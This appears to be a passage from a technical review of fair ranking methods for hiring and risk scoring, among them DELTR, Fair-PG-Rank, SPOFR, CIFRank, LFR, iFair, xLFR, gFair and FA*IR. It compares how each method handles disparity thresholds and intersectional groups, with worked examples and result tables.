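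The size of the penalty also depends on the length of the list. One experiment ranked lists of 200 people, about a tenth of them women, by expertise. Even if no woman had any chance of first place, the men's average chance would be only 0.0056 and the penalty would be about 0.00003. Zehlike and colleagues therefore used weights of 20,000 and 200,000. In the four-person example, a weight of 200,000 would raise the penalty to more than 10,000, compared with a ranking loss of about 1.

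The penalty weights in their five experiments ranged from 3,000 to 50 million. For one set of law students, the larger weight was 50,000 when women were the protected group and 50 million when Black students were. Without a penalty, the model had placed every Black student at the bottom, including those with good marks. The researchers chose the weights by comparing the sizes of the loss and the penalty, and acknowledged that there was still no systematic method. They set no target disparity for DELTR and tested it on only two groups at a time.

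### Fair-PG-Rank

DELTR's penalty depends only on the chance of being ranked first and does not account for merit. Fair-PG-Rank, the method in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, covers the whole list and makes exposure proportional to merit. Workday, which is now being sued over its hiring tools, partly funded the paper.

Its motivating example has ten job candidates. Five men each have a 0.89 probability of being relevant to the employer, and five women each have a 0.88 probability, so ranking by probability puts all the men first. With the usual exposure curve, the men's mean exposure is 0.59 and the women's is 0.32. The men therefore get 85% more exposure for a 1% higher probability of relevance.

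Fair-PG-Rank replaces the fixed ranking with a lottery. It draws the first place using probabilities like DELTR's, removes the winner, draws the second place from those who remain, and so on. Expected exposure then changes smoothly as scores change, whereas in a fixed ranking it jumps when two people trade places. If A is the group with more merit on average, the disparity is:

disparity = max(0, exposure(A)/merit(A) − exposure(B)/merit(B))

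For the ten candidates this comes to 0.59/0.89 − 0.32/0.88 = 0.30. The measure is one-sided, like DELTR's, but it penalizes only excess exposure for the group with more merit. It relies on the accuracy term to prevent excess exposure for the group with less merit.

The training algorithm is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique. At each step, the computer draws several rankings from the current lottery and measures the NDCG and disparity of each. It then adjusts the model's weights to make rankings with high NDCG and low disparity more likely, with λ setting the balance between the two.

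In a simulation, each candidate's merit was the sum of two features, but the researchers replaced the second feature with zero for the minority group. As λ rose, the model relied less on the faulty feature. The rankings also became more random, which evens out exposure over many draws but not necessarily in the single draw an employer uses to fill one job.

On German credit records, disparity between women and men fell as λ rose. The formula is defined for two groups, and the developer does not set a target for it.

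### Whether heavier penalties reduce disparity

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a fairness term to training reliably reduces disparity. Konstantinov and Lampert treat ranking as a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to return each item. Their penalty is the absolute difference between two groups' average selection probabilities, and a developer can add it to almost any ranking loss. They tested it on searches for scientific papers, grouped by the authors' seniority, and on web passages, grouped by internet domain. Their penalty reduced disparity consistently, but disparity under the competing methods, including DELTR, moved "erratically" as the fairness weights changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DELTR because they measured gaps in selection, while DELTR minimizes a gap in the chances of being ranked first.

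*Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed to cope with unreliable labels, such as records of who reoffended. It treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a probability distribution over rankings, and the other chooses who is relevant so as to make those rankings perform as badly as possible, while still matching the average features of relevant people in the training data. The paper defines fairness as exactly equal exposure, but the algorithm replaces this constraint with a penalty.

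They compared methods on lists of ten people, with two groups in each dataset. They ran every method at many weights and reported the smallest gap in mean exposure that it reached:

| Method | Adult income data (gender) | COMPAS reoffending data (race) | German credit data (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memarrast and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Fair-PG-Rank | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| DELTR | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.128 |

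An organization with a threshold of ε = 0.1 on this measure could have used either of the first two methods. DELTR would have missed the threshold at every weight tried, up to a million, probably because equal chances of being ranked first do not imply equal exposure further down the ranking.

Averaging can also hide disparities. Konstantinov and Lampert average over all lists before comparing the groups, so a job where women rank higher can offset one where men do. DELTR and Fair-PG-Rank avoid this by calculating a non-negative gap for each list, but averaging these gaps can still hide a large one. If nine lists have a disparity of 0.02 and the tenth has 0.42, the average is only 0.06.

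Konstantinov and Lampert also proved a limit on how much worse disparity can be on new data than in training. The limit shrinks as the number of training lists grows, and it is inversely proportional to the share of the smallest group. It is very loose. For a linear model with ten weights and 100,000 training lists of ten people, half of them women, the formula gives a limit of 0.84 at 95% confidence. For a group that makes up 5% of the people, the limit is ten times as high.

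### A threshold inside the model

Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, enforce a stated limit on every list. Their system, SPOFR, works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts a score for each applicant.
2. An optimizer fills in a table of probabilities, with a row for each applicant and a column for each rank. Every row and every column must sum to 1, and each group's mean exposure must lie within ε of the mean for the whole list. Among the tables that qualify, the optimizer picks the one with the highest expected DCG according to the predicted scores.
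3. Training calculates how far this table falls short of the best fair table when the true scores are used, and adjusts the network to reduce the shortfall.

The last step is difficult because a small change in a score usually leaves the table unchanged but sometimes makes it jump. Kotary and colleagues address this by solving the optimization with the true scores, and again with double the predicted scores minus the true scores. The difference between the two resulting tables gives the direction in which to adjust the network.

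Each finished table corresponds to a random choice among rankings, at most 362 of them for a list of 20. The limit held on 100% of the test lists, and the average disparity was well below it. The limit held by design, because there is always a table that meets it: one that gives everyone the same chance of every rank makes all exposures equal.

However, the guarantee covers only expected exposure in the lottery, so a single draw can be much more unequal. Two groups can also differ by up to 2ε, because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall mean. The optimizer needs every applicant's group label when it ranks them, not only during training. Computation also grows quickly with the length of the list. All the experiments used lists of 20 applicants, which need a table of 400 entries, while a list of 1,000 would need a table of a million.

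Kotary and colleagues compared SPOFR with DELTR and another penalty method, and found that heavier penalties did not consistently reduce disparities. They also tested with two to seven groups, but these were web pages sorted into bands by a quality score. They divided their credit data into two groups by the purpose of the loan. The paper therefore does not test SPOFR, the only method here that meets a prescribed threshold, on race, gender, or the two combined.

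### Fairness in the top k

Two methods from 2025 return to penalties and improve what the penalty measures. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers only exposure in the top k, because many decisions depend only on the top of the list. It adds up the exposure of a group's members in the top k and divides by the size of the whole group. A group with nobody in the top k therefore scores zero, wherever its members rank below that. The penalty is half the squared difference between two groups' scores.

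Membership of the top k changes abruptly, which makes it awkward to train on. Zhang and colleagues first look for a cutoff score t that minimizes:

(k + c) × t + sum of max(0, s(i) − t)

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. As t rises, this expression falls while more than k people score above t, and then rises. Its minimum is therefore at the score of the person in place k + 1, which serves as the cutoff. With scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4 and k = 2, the cutoff is 6. A smooth curve gives people well above the cutoff a value near 1 and those well below it a value near 0, and the penalty multiplies each person's exposure by that value. Running averages let the computer estimate all this from samples instead of processing a long list at every step.

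In practice, Zhang and colleagues ignore how a change in the model would move people across the cutoff. The penalty then acts mainly on people already in the top k, and helps those just below the cutoff only indirectly, by pushing others down.

They say that their approach is theoretically guaranteed to satisfy fairness constraints. Their theorem proves only that the algorithm reaches a point where small changes no longer improve the combined loss. It does not limit the disparity at that point.

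Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film recommendations, comparing horror films with other films, documentaries with other films, and films from before 1990 with later ones. They used k = 50, 100 and 200 and weights from zero to about a billion. At the same disparity, their rankings were more accurate than those of the competing methods. They set no target disparity and list the restriction to two groups as a limitation.

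### LambdaFair

Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando, in *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking*, adapt LambdaMART, which applies LambdaRank's pairwise pushes to decision trees. LambdaFair combines two pushes on each candidate:

total push = α × accuracy push + (1 − α) × fairness push

To make the ranking fairer, training aims to lower a measure called rND, which compares the protected group's share of the top 5, top 10, top 15 and so on with its share of the whole list. Higher places count more. Dividing by the worst possible result scales rND from 0 to 1, where lower is fairer.

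The training data determine who should rank above whom for accuracy, but not whom to move for fairness, and a careless choice makes the two objectives conflict. Suppose four unqualified men hold the first four places, followed by a qualified woman and then an unqualified woman, and fairness requires one woman in each half of the list. Moving either woman into the top half would meet this requirement. But if the fairness objective moves up the unqualified woman while the accuracy objective moves up the qualified one, both end up in the top half and the bottom half has only men.

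Marcuzzi and colleagues tried three solutions. The first considers every swap of two candidates and favours those that lower rND, without regard to accuracy. The second builds the fairest possible order, makes it as accurate as that fairness allows, and moves the ranking towards it. The third builds the most accurate order and uses fairness only to arrange equally qualified candidates.

With the second strategy, rND for the top 15 in German credit data fell from 0.29 to 0.20 between age groups and from 0.21 to 0.19 between women and men. In Connecticut mortgage data, rND between women and men stayed at 0.19. The model's rankings are about as balanced as a shuffled list, since 50 people in random order, a third of them women, would have an average rND of about 0.19. The model can hardly do better, because the researchers removed the protected attribute from its input data. Without that attribute,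 it can make rank unrelated to gender but can't ensure that each list has its share of women. An organization that set ε = 0.1 on rND would need another method.

Marcuzzi and colleagues set no such target for LambdaFair. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the lowest rND. Training LambdaFair took 8 minutes on the credit and mortgage data, while a rival method took about 19 hours. At those speeds, trying 20 settings would take less than three hours with LambdaFair and about 16 days with the other method.

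### From two groups to every intersection

Only one of these methods received a disparity limit, and the same one is alone in having more than two groups in its tests.

| Method | What the developer sets | Result against a stated limit | Groups compared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELTR | Penalty weight | No limit given | 2 |
| Fair-PG-Rank | Penalty weight | No limit given | 2 |
| Konstantinov and Lampert | Penalty weight | No limit given | 2 |
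| Memarrast and colleagues | Penalty weight | No limit given | 2 |
| SPOFR | Disparity limit | Met on every test list | 2 to 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Penalty weight | No limit given | 2 |
| LambdaFair | Balance of two pushes | No limit given | 2 |

Methods usually cover intersections by merging all the attributes into one. For example, the 18 combinations of gender, race and disability become 18 values of a single attribute, and the method treats each value as a group. *APFEx* (2025) does this for classifiers, not rankings. It keeps accuracy and fairness as separate objectives and looks for a set of best compromises, from which someone still has to choose. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), which was also not designed for rankings, aims at intersectional fairness with a penalty that lets the user choose any balance between accuracy and fairness.

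With many groups, a ranking model's penalty has to combine many gaps. Zehlike and colleagues wrote that DELTR could use the average or the largest gap, but they did not test either. An average can hide the worst-off group, just as it can with selection rates. Kotary and colleagues criticize an earlier method for a similar reason. It limits the sum of all pairwise gaps, so a single group's gaps can make up the whole permitted total. Giving each group its own weight would avoid this, but trying just five values for each of 18 weights means testing almost four trillion combinations.

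Many groups will also be empty, and a group without members has no mean exposure. If 20 applicants come at random from 18 equally common groups, about six groups will have nobody on the list. With 72 groups, about 54 will be empty. The developer can skip the empty groups, but then rare groups seldom influence training. Counting an empty group's exposure as zero would penalize the model for something no ranking can change.

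The remaining groups compete for the same exposure, so penalties for different gaps can conflict. Suppose White men rank highest on average, Black women lowest, and White women and Black men in between. A penalty for the gender gap pushes White women up, while a penalty for the racial gap pushes them down. Penalizing only the largest gap avoids this conflict, but the lowest group can change from one step to the next, and training may keep switching between groups. A model with ten weights can also rarely equalize 18 groups. LambdaFair's measure has another problem, because an average group among 18 should have about 6% of the places, but in a top 5 each group has either none or at least 20%.

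SPOFR avoids several of these problems because its optimizer changes the ranking directly. It can handle overlapping groups by adding a limit for each, and it can leave out empty groups. But with 72 groups and 20 applicants, nearly every applicant is alone in their group. Limiting each group's exposure then means limiting each person's exposure, and a strict ε makes the ranking nearly random, so that qualifications hardly count.

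### Language-model rankers

No published method appears to train a language-model ranker to a stated fairness threshold for intersectional groups, though recent work covers parts of the problem. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compared the fairness of existing language-model rerankers, which reorder the results of a first search, on eight attributes including gender, age and geography. Fairness differed strongly between attributes for every reranker, probably because some attributes are easier to read from the text than others. The study examined each attribute separately and did not train the models to be fairer.

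*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) presents a method that needs no additional training for fairness. Its model represents each word as a weighted mix of meanings, and a setting λ adjusts those weights during ranking. The method deals only with gender. Bias was lower at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 1, but neither value defines an acceptable level of bias.

*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trains for fairness at the level of topics, changing only the reranker in a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them. The paper cites Dwork and Ilvento's result that components which are each fair to groups may be unfair when combined, and argues that correcting one component can be enough. However, a reranker can't bring back a document that the first search left out. In hiring, it likewise couldn't bring back an applicant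 whom an earlier filter had rejected.

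## Correcting the training data before the model learns

A penalty or constraint changes what a model optimizes but not the training data. If past recruiters scored Black women lower than their qualifications deserved, a developer can instead correct the data, then train an ordinary ranking model on the corrected data. Researchers call this pre-processing. Some methods use a causal model to estimate how race and gender changed each score. Others change every applicant's features so that they reveal less about group membership.

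### CIFRank and the moving company

*Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) presents CIFRank, a method that starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the paper's main example, a moving company ranks applicants by a qualification score. Arrows straight from gender and race to the score represent direct discrimination. Gender also affects weight-lifting ability, which affects the score. The developer has to draw this graph, and CIFRank estimates only the strength of each arrow from data.

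With the weights that Yang and colleagues chose for their simulation, the model is:

ability = 2 − woman + own ability

score = 0.8 × ability − 0.12 × woman − 0.08 × Black − c × woman × Black

"Woman" and "Black" are each 1 or 0, and "own ability" is the part of a person's ability that gender doesn't explain. The 2 is an arbitrary starting value that keeps the numbers positive. The score also has a personal component, which is zero in the example below.

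The term with c is the interaction, a deduction that only Black women receive. Without it, the model could represent a Black woman's disadvantage only as the sum of the deductions for race and gender. Yang and colleagues include interactions in their general formula but list no interaction weight for the moving company, so c is zero here.

CIFRank then calculates each applicant's counterfactual score, the score the applicant would have had as a member of one reference group. Yang and colleagues use the most disadvantaged group, here Black women.

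A White man whose own ability is 0.2 has a total ability of 2.2 and a score of 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. As a Black woman, he would have a total ability of 2 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and a score of 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.76. A Black woman whose own ability is 0.5 keeps her score of 1.00 because she already belongs to the reference group. He scored 0.76 more than she did before the correction and scores 0.24 less after it.

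Yang and colleagues call the choice of reference group "essentially arbitrary", and it doesn't affect the order in this model. If everyone were scored as a White man, the man would have 1.76 and the woman 2.00, so she would again lead by 0.24.

### Deciding which causes are legitimate

The company could object that movers have to lift things. If it treats lifting ability as a legitimate reason for a lower score, CIFRank leaves the man's ability at 2.2 and removes only the direct effects of gender and race. His score is then 1.56, and he stays ahead.

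| Treatment of lifting ability | White man | Black woman | Average gap between White men and Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legitimate cause | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Not a legitimate cause | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 |

A legitimate cause is called a resolving variable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines it as a variable that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". The paper uses the example of admissions to Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher. Whether Berkeley treated women fairly then depends on whether choice of department is an acceptable explanation.

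Calling a trait legitimate is therefore a way of choosing a fairness threshold. The moving company accepts an average gap of 0.80 when it treats lifting ability as legitimate, although nobody has written that number down. The choice is also coarse, because this label lets the company choose a gap of 0.80 or 0, but not 0.20. However, CIFRank lets a trait be legitimate for one attribute and not for another, and a graph with several traits offers more combinations.

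COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows how much can depend on the label. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 people from lowest to highest risk, as if to prioritize them for release or support. White men were 25% of the group but held 33–38% of the first 500, 1,000 and 1,500 places, while Black men were 59% of the group and held 46–49% of those places.

The disputed trait is the number of prior arrests, which may reflect racial discrimination. When the researchers treated it as legitimate, Black men and women gained places and White men lost many. When they didn't, the first 500 places went only to Black people, while the first 1,000 and 1,500 were close to proportional. Even a full correction of average scores therefore doesn't ensure balance at the top. Ties may be the reason, since COMPAS scores are whole numbers up to 10. If many people share the lowest score,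 an adjustment that differs by race moves everyone in one group with that score ahead of everyone in the other group with the same score.

Another doubt is that the method seems to overcorrect in the simulated moving company. With lifting ability treated as a legitimate cause, the corrected ranking selected Black men at 1.5 times their share of the applicants and White men at just over their share. Race has no effect on lifting ability in this simulation, so removing exactly the direct effect of race should have given the two groups equal rates.

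Neither correction greatly reduced the total original score of the people selected, which was the researchers' measure of loss. The total fell by at most 1% for the moving company and by 3–10% for COMPAS. A longer preprint, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020), also ranks patients by their use of medical care, where the total fell by 13.6–18.8%. A few patients there had far higher scores than everyone else, so replacing any of them reduced the total considerably.

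Developers can't determine from data which causes are legitimate, and often can't even identify the causes. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, even after someone has labelled the legitimate causes, no test based only on observed data can determine in general whether a predictor still discriminates through other paths, because different causal graphs can produce the same data. CIFRank also assumes that the graph omits no common cause of a trait and the score. If experience raised both lifting ability and the score but the developer left it out of the graph, the estimated effects would be wrong.

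The default for traits that nobody has examined therefore matters a great deal. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, on which any influence of race or gender is a problem unless it passes through a legitimate cause. On the opposite, "benevolent" view, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. Yang and colleagues take the sceptical view, so the burden of proof falls on whoever calls a trait legitimate. That is a sound default for arrests. A moving company should be able to justify lifting ability as a legitimate trait fairly easily, provided that its test measures what the job requires.

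### Training on the corrected scores

To rank new applicants, Yang and colleagues trained ListNet, an algorithm that learns from whole ranked lists, on corrected data from the moving company. They tested it on new applicants both with and without correcting those applicants' data.

| Training data | New applicants not corrected | New applicants corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – |
| Corrected, lifting ability legitimate | 68% | 83% |
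| Corrected, lifting ability not legitimate | 27% | 91% |

The percentages are average precision, which compares the model's top places with those of a reference ranking. The pattern makes sense only if the corrected models are compared with the corrected order. If so, the 27% means that training on corrected data mostly failed to carry the correction over to new people. This is because the model learns that ability predicts the score, which is still true after the correction, and a new female applicant's recorded ability still includes the effect of gender.

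Correcting new applicants' data requires knowing their race and gender, which data protection law may prevent. *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment* (Rus, de Rijke and Yates, 2023) therefore trains a ranker on data corrected with CIFRank, then ranks new applicants without using their group labels. The paper uses BIOS, a collection of online biographies sorted by occupation, and four groups that combine gender with a nationality inferred from the person's name. It reports more diverse top tens with no harm to performance.

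They also found that one causal model doesn't work for every occupation, because the direction of bias varies between occupations. For example, women are over-represented among the top-ranked nurses, and men among the top-ranked software engineers. These biases largely cancel out when averaged over all occupations. European men held 58% of the top ten places for comedians. A single model for all occupations raised this to 64%, while a separate model for each occupation lowered it to 48%. But separate models didn't always help. Among accountants, the share of African, Asian and Latin American women fell from 6% to 2%.

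### Prototypes

Learned representations need no causal graph. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced LFR, which describes each person by their similarity to a small number of typical profiles, called prototypes, that it learns during training.

Suppose the only feature is years of experience and there are prototypes at 2 and 6 years. An applicant with 5 years is 3 years from the first prototype and 1 year from the second. LFR turns each distance d into e^(−d) and scales the results to sum to 1, which gives shares of 0.12 and 0.88. The applicant's new value is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 6 = 5.52 years. The squared difference between the old and new values, 0.27, is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much information the change destroys.

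The fairness loss compares groups. If women's average shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and men's are 0.4 and 0.6, the differences add up to 0.4. LFR chooses prototypes that minimize a weighted sum:

total loss = A × fairness loss + B × reconstruction loss + C × prediction loss

The prediction loss measures how well the new description predicts the outcome. When the fairness loss is zero, any score that is a weighted sum of the shares has the same average for women and men. Equal averages are not enough for a fair ranking. If every man has a share of 0.5 in the experienced prototype, while half of the women have 0.9 and the other half have 0.1, the averages match, but a ranking by that share puts women in all the top places.

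Zemel and colleagues wanted an impartial party to build the representation. A vendor could then train any classifier it liked, but only on the cleaned data. The impartial party would also choose A, B and C, and so decide how much disparity to accept. The researchers filled both roles in their own experiments.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, use prototypes to treat similar individuals alike. They give an example from Xing, a German job site, where a search for a "brand strategist" returned a gender-balanced top ten. A man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education was in fifth place, while a woman with 123 and 56 was in thirtieth. Their fairness loss compares distances between pairs of people:

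fairness loss = sum over all pairs of (new distance − original distance without protected attributes)²

Two people with similar qualifications thus remain close together, whatever their gender. The paper's definition of fairness includes a tolerance ε for each pair's change in distance, but the algorithm doesn't enforce it. Instead, it minimizes a weighted sum of the fairness loss and the reconstruction loss. Lahoti and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 100 and acknowledged that it is hard to decide which goal is more important.

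On the Xing data, iFair raised consistency, which measures how close the scores of similar people are, from 0.93 to 1.00. But average precision fell from 1.00 to 0.76, and women's share of the top ten fell from 32.5% to 31.1%. Treating similar people alike doesn't guarantee balance between groups. A model that gave everyone the same score would also have a consistency of 1.00, so a perfect value doesn't prove that a ranking is good.

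In *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) compared CIFRank, LFR and iFair without using group labels for new applicants. On BIOS, the protected gender's share of the top ten rose from 20% to 22% with CIFRank, 26% with LFR and 27% with iFair. NDCG was 0.86 for the original model, 0.93 with CIFRank, 0.77 with LFR and 0.52 with iFair. On Xing, none of the methods raised the share by more than two percentage points.

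None of these methods guarantees a given level of disparity. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) comes closer by proving that the amount of information a representation contains about a protected attribute limits how much selection rates can differ under any decision rule that uses the representation. A developer could then set a limit before knowing what model a vendor will build. The paper tested this on income and health records, not on rankings.

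### Comparing fewer subgroups

LFR handles two groups, and iFair ignores groups. *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) extends both methods to intersectional groups. xLFR applies LFR's fairness loss to pairs of these groups, so that the groups' members are, on average, equally similar to each prototype. gFair adapts iFair's loss to pairs of people from different groups and adds a term that preserves distances within each group. gFair also learns a weight for each feature, and a weight near zero can show that the feature is a proxy for race or gender.

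The number of pairs grows quickly, so the researchers tested whether training can skip most of them:

| Strategy | What training compares | Comparisons with 4 groups | Comparisons with 18 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Every pair of groups | 6 | 153 |
| Dynamic | Every pair, to find and reduce the largest gap | 6 | 153 |
| Control group | Each group with one fixed group | 3 | 17 |
| Extremes | Two groups that differ in every attribute | 1 | 1 |

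The control group is either the most advantaged group (control A) or the most disadvantaged (control D). Using the most advantaged group can be criticized for treating the privileged as the norm. When the most disadvantaged group is too small for stable training, a version called proxy extremes compares two larger groups that are also opposites. The researchers also tried correcting each attribute independently, ignoring intersections.

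Comparing only the extremes relies on the assumption that disadvantages tend to add up, so that closing the widest gap should also help the groups in between. When they don't add up, the comparison can miss disparities. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, a classifier accepts only Black men and White women. Comparing the two extremes, Black women and White men, would find no disparity because the selection rate is zero for both.

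Rus and colleagues trained RankNet on the corrected data and averaged the results over five random splits. They used three datasets:

- COMPAS, with 4,163 people grouped by gender and race. They examined the top 500.
- BIOS, with up to 5,000 people in each of 27 occupations, grouped by gender and nationality. They examined the top 10.
- MEPS, a US survey of health care, with 10,766 people grouped by gender and race, and in a further test also by age. They examined the top 100, ranking people by how much care they used as a stand-in for how much they needed.

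With two attributes, most gains for the worst-off group were modest. Each cell below gives that group's share of the top places, followed by NDCG. The ranges for xLFR and gFair cover all their strategies.

| Method | COMPAS | BIOS | MEPS, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10; 1.00 | 0.11; 0.71 | 0.17; 0.75 |
| CIFRank | 0.11; 0.97 | 0.11; 0.71 | 0.16; 0.30 |
| iFair | 0.15; 0.97 | 0.13; 0.72 | 0.22; 0.76 |
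| xLFR | 0.09–0.11; 0.84–0.99 | 0.11–0.14; 0.71–0.72 | 0.18–0.24; 0.66–0.84 |
| gFair | 0.10–0.12; 0.78–0.99 | 0.11–0.14; 0.72 | 0.20–0.22; 0.72–0.81 |

On COMPAS, iFair helped the worst-off group more than any version of the two new methods did, although it wasn't designed for groups.

The most striking result comes from MEPS with three attributes. In the next table, "balance" measures how closely the groups' shares of the top 100 match their shares of the people with high scores, and higher is better.

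| Method and strategy | Balance | Worst-off group's share | NDCG | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | – |
| CIFRank | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1 |
| iFair | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 946 |
| xLFR, pairwise | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 2,521 |
| xLFR, dynamic | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 2,521 |
| xLFR, independent | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 2,475 |
| xLFR, control D | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 2,146 |
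| xLFR, control A | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 2,130 |
| xLFR, extremes | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 2,019 |
| xLFR, proxy extremes | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 2,019 |
| gFair, pairwise | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 3,609 |
| gFair, dynamic | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 3,520 |
| gFair, independent | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 10,571 |
| gFair, control D | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1,534 |
| gFair, control A | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2,288 |
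| gFair, extremes | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 98 |
| gFair, proxy extremes | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 98 |

With xLFR and proxy extremes, the worst-off group went from one place in the top 100 to nine, while NDCG fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. This was the best result among 14 variants on one dataset, and the table gives no margins of error. The same strategy did not help this group under gFair. On COMPAS, xLFR with proxy extremes lowered the worst-off group's share from 0.10 to 0.09. The researchers attribute this to bias that doesn't compound evenly in that dataset.

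Rus and colleagues write that all the methods except xLFR with independent correction show "no loss or a small loss" in NDCG, but their table shows larger losses. The statement appears in their discussion of the two-attribute results, where NDCG fell from 1.00 to 0.78 for two versions of gFair on COMPAS and from 0.75 to 0.30 for CIFRank on MEPS. With three attributes on MEPS, it fell from 0.75 to between 0.44 and 0.48 for three of the seven xLFR variants. The small size of the worst-off group doesn't explain the pattern well, because NDCG rose to 0.77 for Control D, which uses that group in every comparison.

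The evidence supports the narrower claim that training can skip most comparisons. Extremes did at least as well as pairwise comparison for the worst-off group in six of the eight combinations of method and dataset, though sometimes with a greater loss of accuracy. Both exceptions were on BIOS, where the group's share was 0.13 with extremes and 0.14 with pairwise comparison. The time saved varied. On MEPS with three attributes, extremes cut gFair's training time by 97% but xLFR's by only 20%.

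### Simulated bias

The researchers also simulated job applicants, each with a set number of years of education and experience. They included a penalty for each disadvantaged attribute and varied the size of the penalty, the size of the groups and the number of attributes, up to four attributes and 16 groups.

The choice between xLFR and gFair mattered more than the choice of comparisons. Using xLFR promoted more people from the worst-off group but lost more accuracy. Using gFair promoted fewer but better-qualified people, and with small groups or four attributes it often failed to raise the worst-off group's share at all. Proxy extremes helped when groups were small.

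These tests favour the extremes strategy because the simulated penalties always add up across attributes, so the two opposite groups have the widest gap by design. Rus and colleagues acknowledge that future simulations should include other patterns of bias.

### No stated threshold

Rus and colleagues tuned the weights on the fairness loss and the other losses, choosing each from 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0. They didn't state an acceptable level of disparity, so the tuning had no threshold to meet. As with penalty weights during training, the remaining disparity had to be measured afterwards.

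A threshold would have changed which method looks best. If a health service required the worst-off group to have at least 5% of the top 100 places, four xLFR variants would pass, and control D would be the obvious choice among them because it has the highest NDCG. If the service required 8%, only proxy extremes would pass. Without a threshold, a developer could also defend choosing gFair with control A, which has an NDCG of 0.80 and gives the group two places.

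### Group data in training and in use

CIFRank needs each new applicant's group label to calculate a full correction. LFR, xLFR and gFair need group labels only for the training data and can then transform new applicants' features without them. Rus and colleagues consider this a practical advantage in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits. They suggest a developer could train on data collected lawfully for the purpose, or on synthetic data that reflect a real population.

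Such data are hard to get because, as Rus and colleagues note, candidates from marginalized communities are less likely to reveal their identity for fear of discrimination. The data may therefore leave out the people the correction is meant to help. Inferring identity from names, as the BIOS experiments do for nationality, fills in missing labels, but the inferred labels are uncertain.

Rus and colleagues also warn developers not to claim that pre-processing has fully removed bias from the data, since it can address only the biases the method accounts for. Checking the result requires comparing groups in the finished rankings, so an organization without group data on the people it ranks can use a corrected model but can't tell whether the rankings meet a fairness threshold.

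## Reordering a model's output, with and without a stated threshold

An organization that knows which groups its applicants belong to can reorder a model's finished list without changing the training data or the model. Researchers call this post-processing. It suits an employer that buys a ranking model and can't retrain it. If enough members of each group applied, a rule for the finished list can also guarantee each group a minimum representation, which a penalty weight can't.

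Most of these methods need someone to state the rule. Pastor and Bonchi (2024), in *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, propose one that instead finds the disadvantaged groups in the data and works out how much to help them. If it works as described, nobody has to choose a fairness threshold.

### A minimum for every prefix

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) sets a minimum number of protected candidates for every prefix of a ranking (the top one, the top two, the top three and so on). A recruiter who stops reading at any point will therefore have seen at least the minimum for that prefix.

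The employer supplies a target share p and a significance level α. FA\*IR accepts a ranking if it could plausibly have come from a series of coin tosses, one for each place, in which the protected group wins with probability p. A prefix of i places with m protected candidates passes if:

F(m; i, p) > α

Here F is the probability that i tosses give the protected group m places or fewer. With p = 0.5, ten tosses give it two or fewer places 5.5% of the time and three or fewer 17.2%. At α = 0.1, the top ten therefore needs at least three protected candidates. The table shows the minimum for other prefixes at the same α.

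| Target share p | First 4 | First 6 | First 8 | First 10 | First 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

FA\*IR sorts the protected and the other candidates separately by score. It then fills each place with the best remaining candidate from either list, or with the best remaining protected candidate if the table requires one. The order within each group never changes. For example, a search for an economist on the job site Xing returned a woman followed by nine men. With p = 0.4, the first nine places need two women, so FA\*IR would move the next woman up to ninth place.

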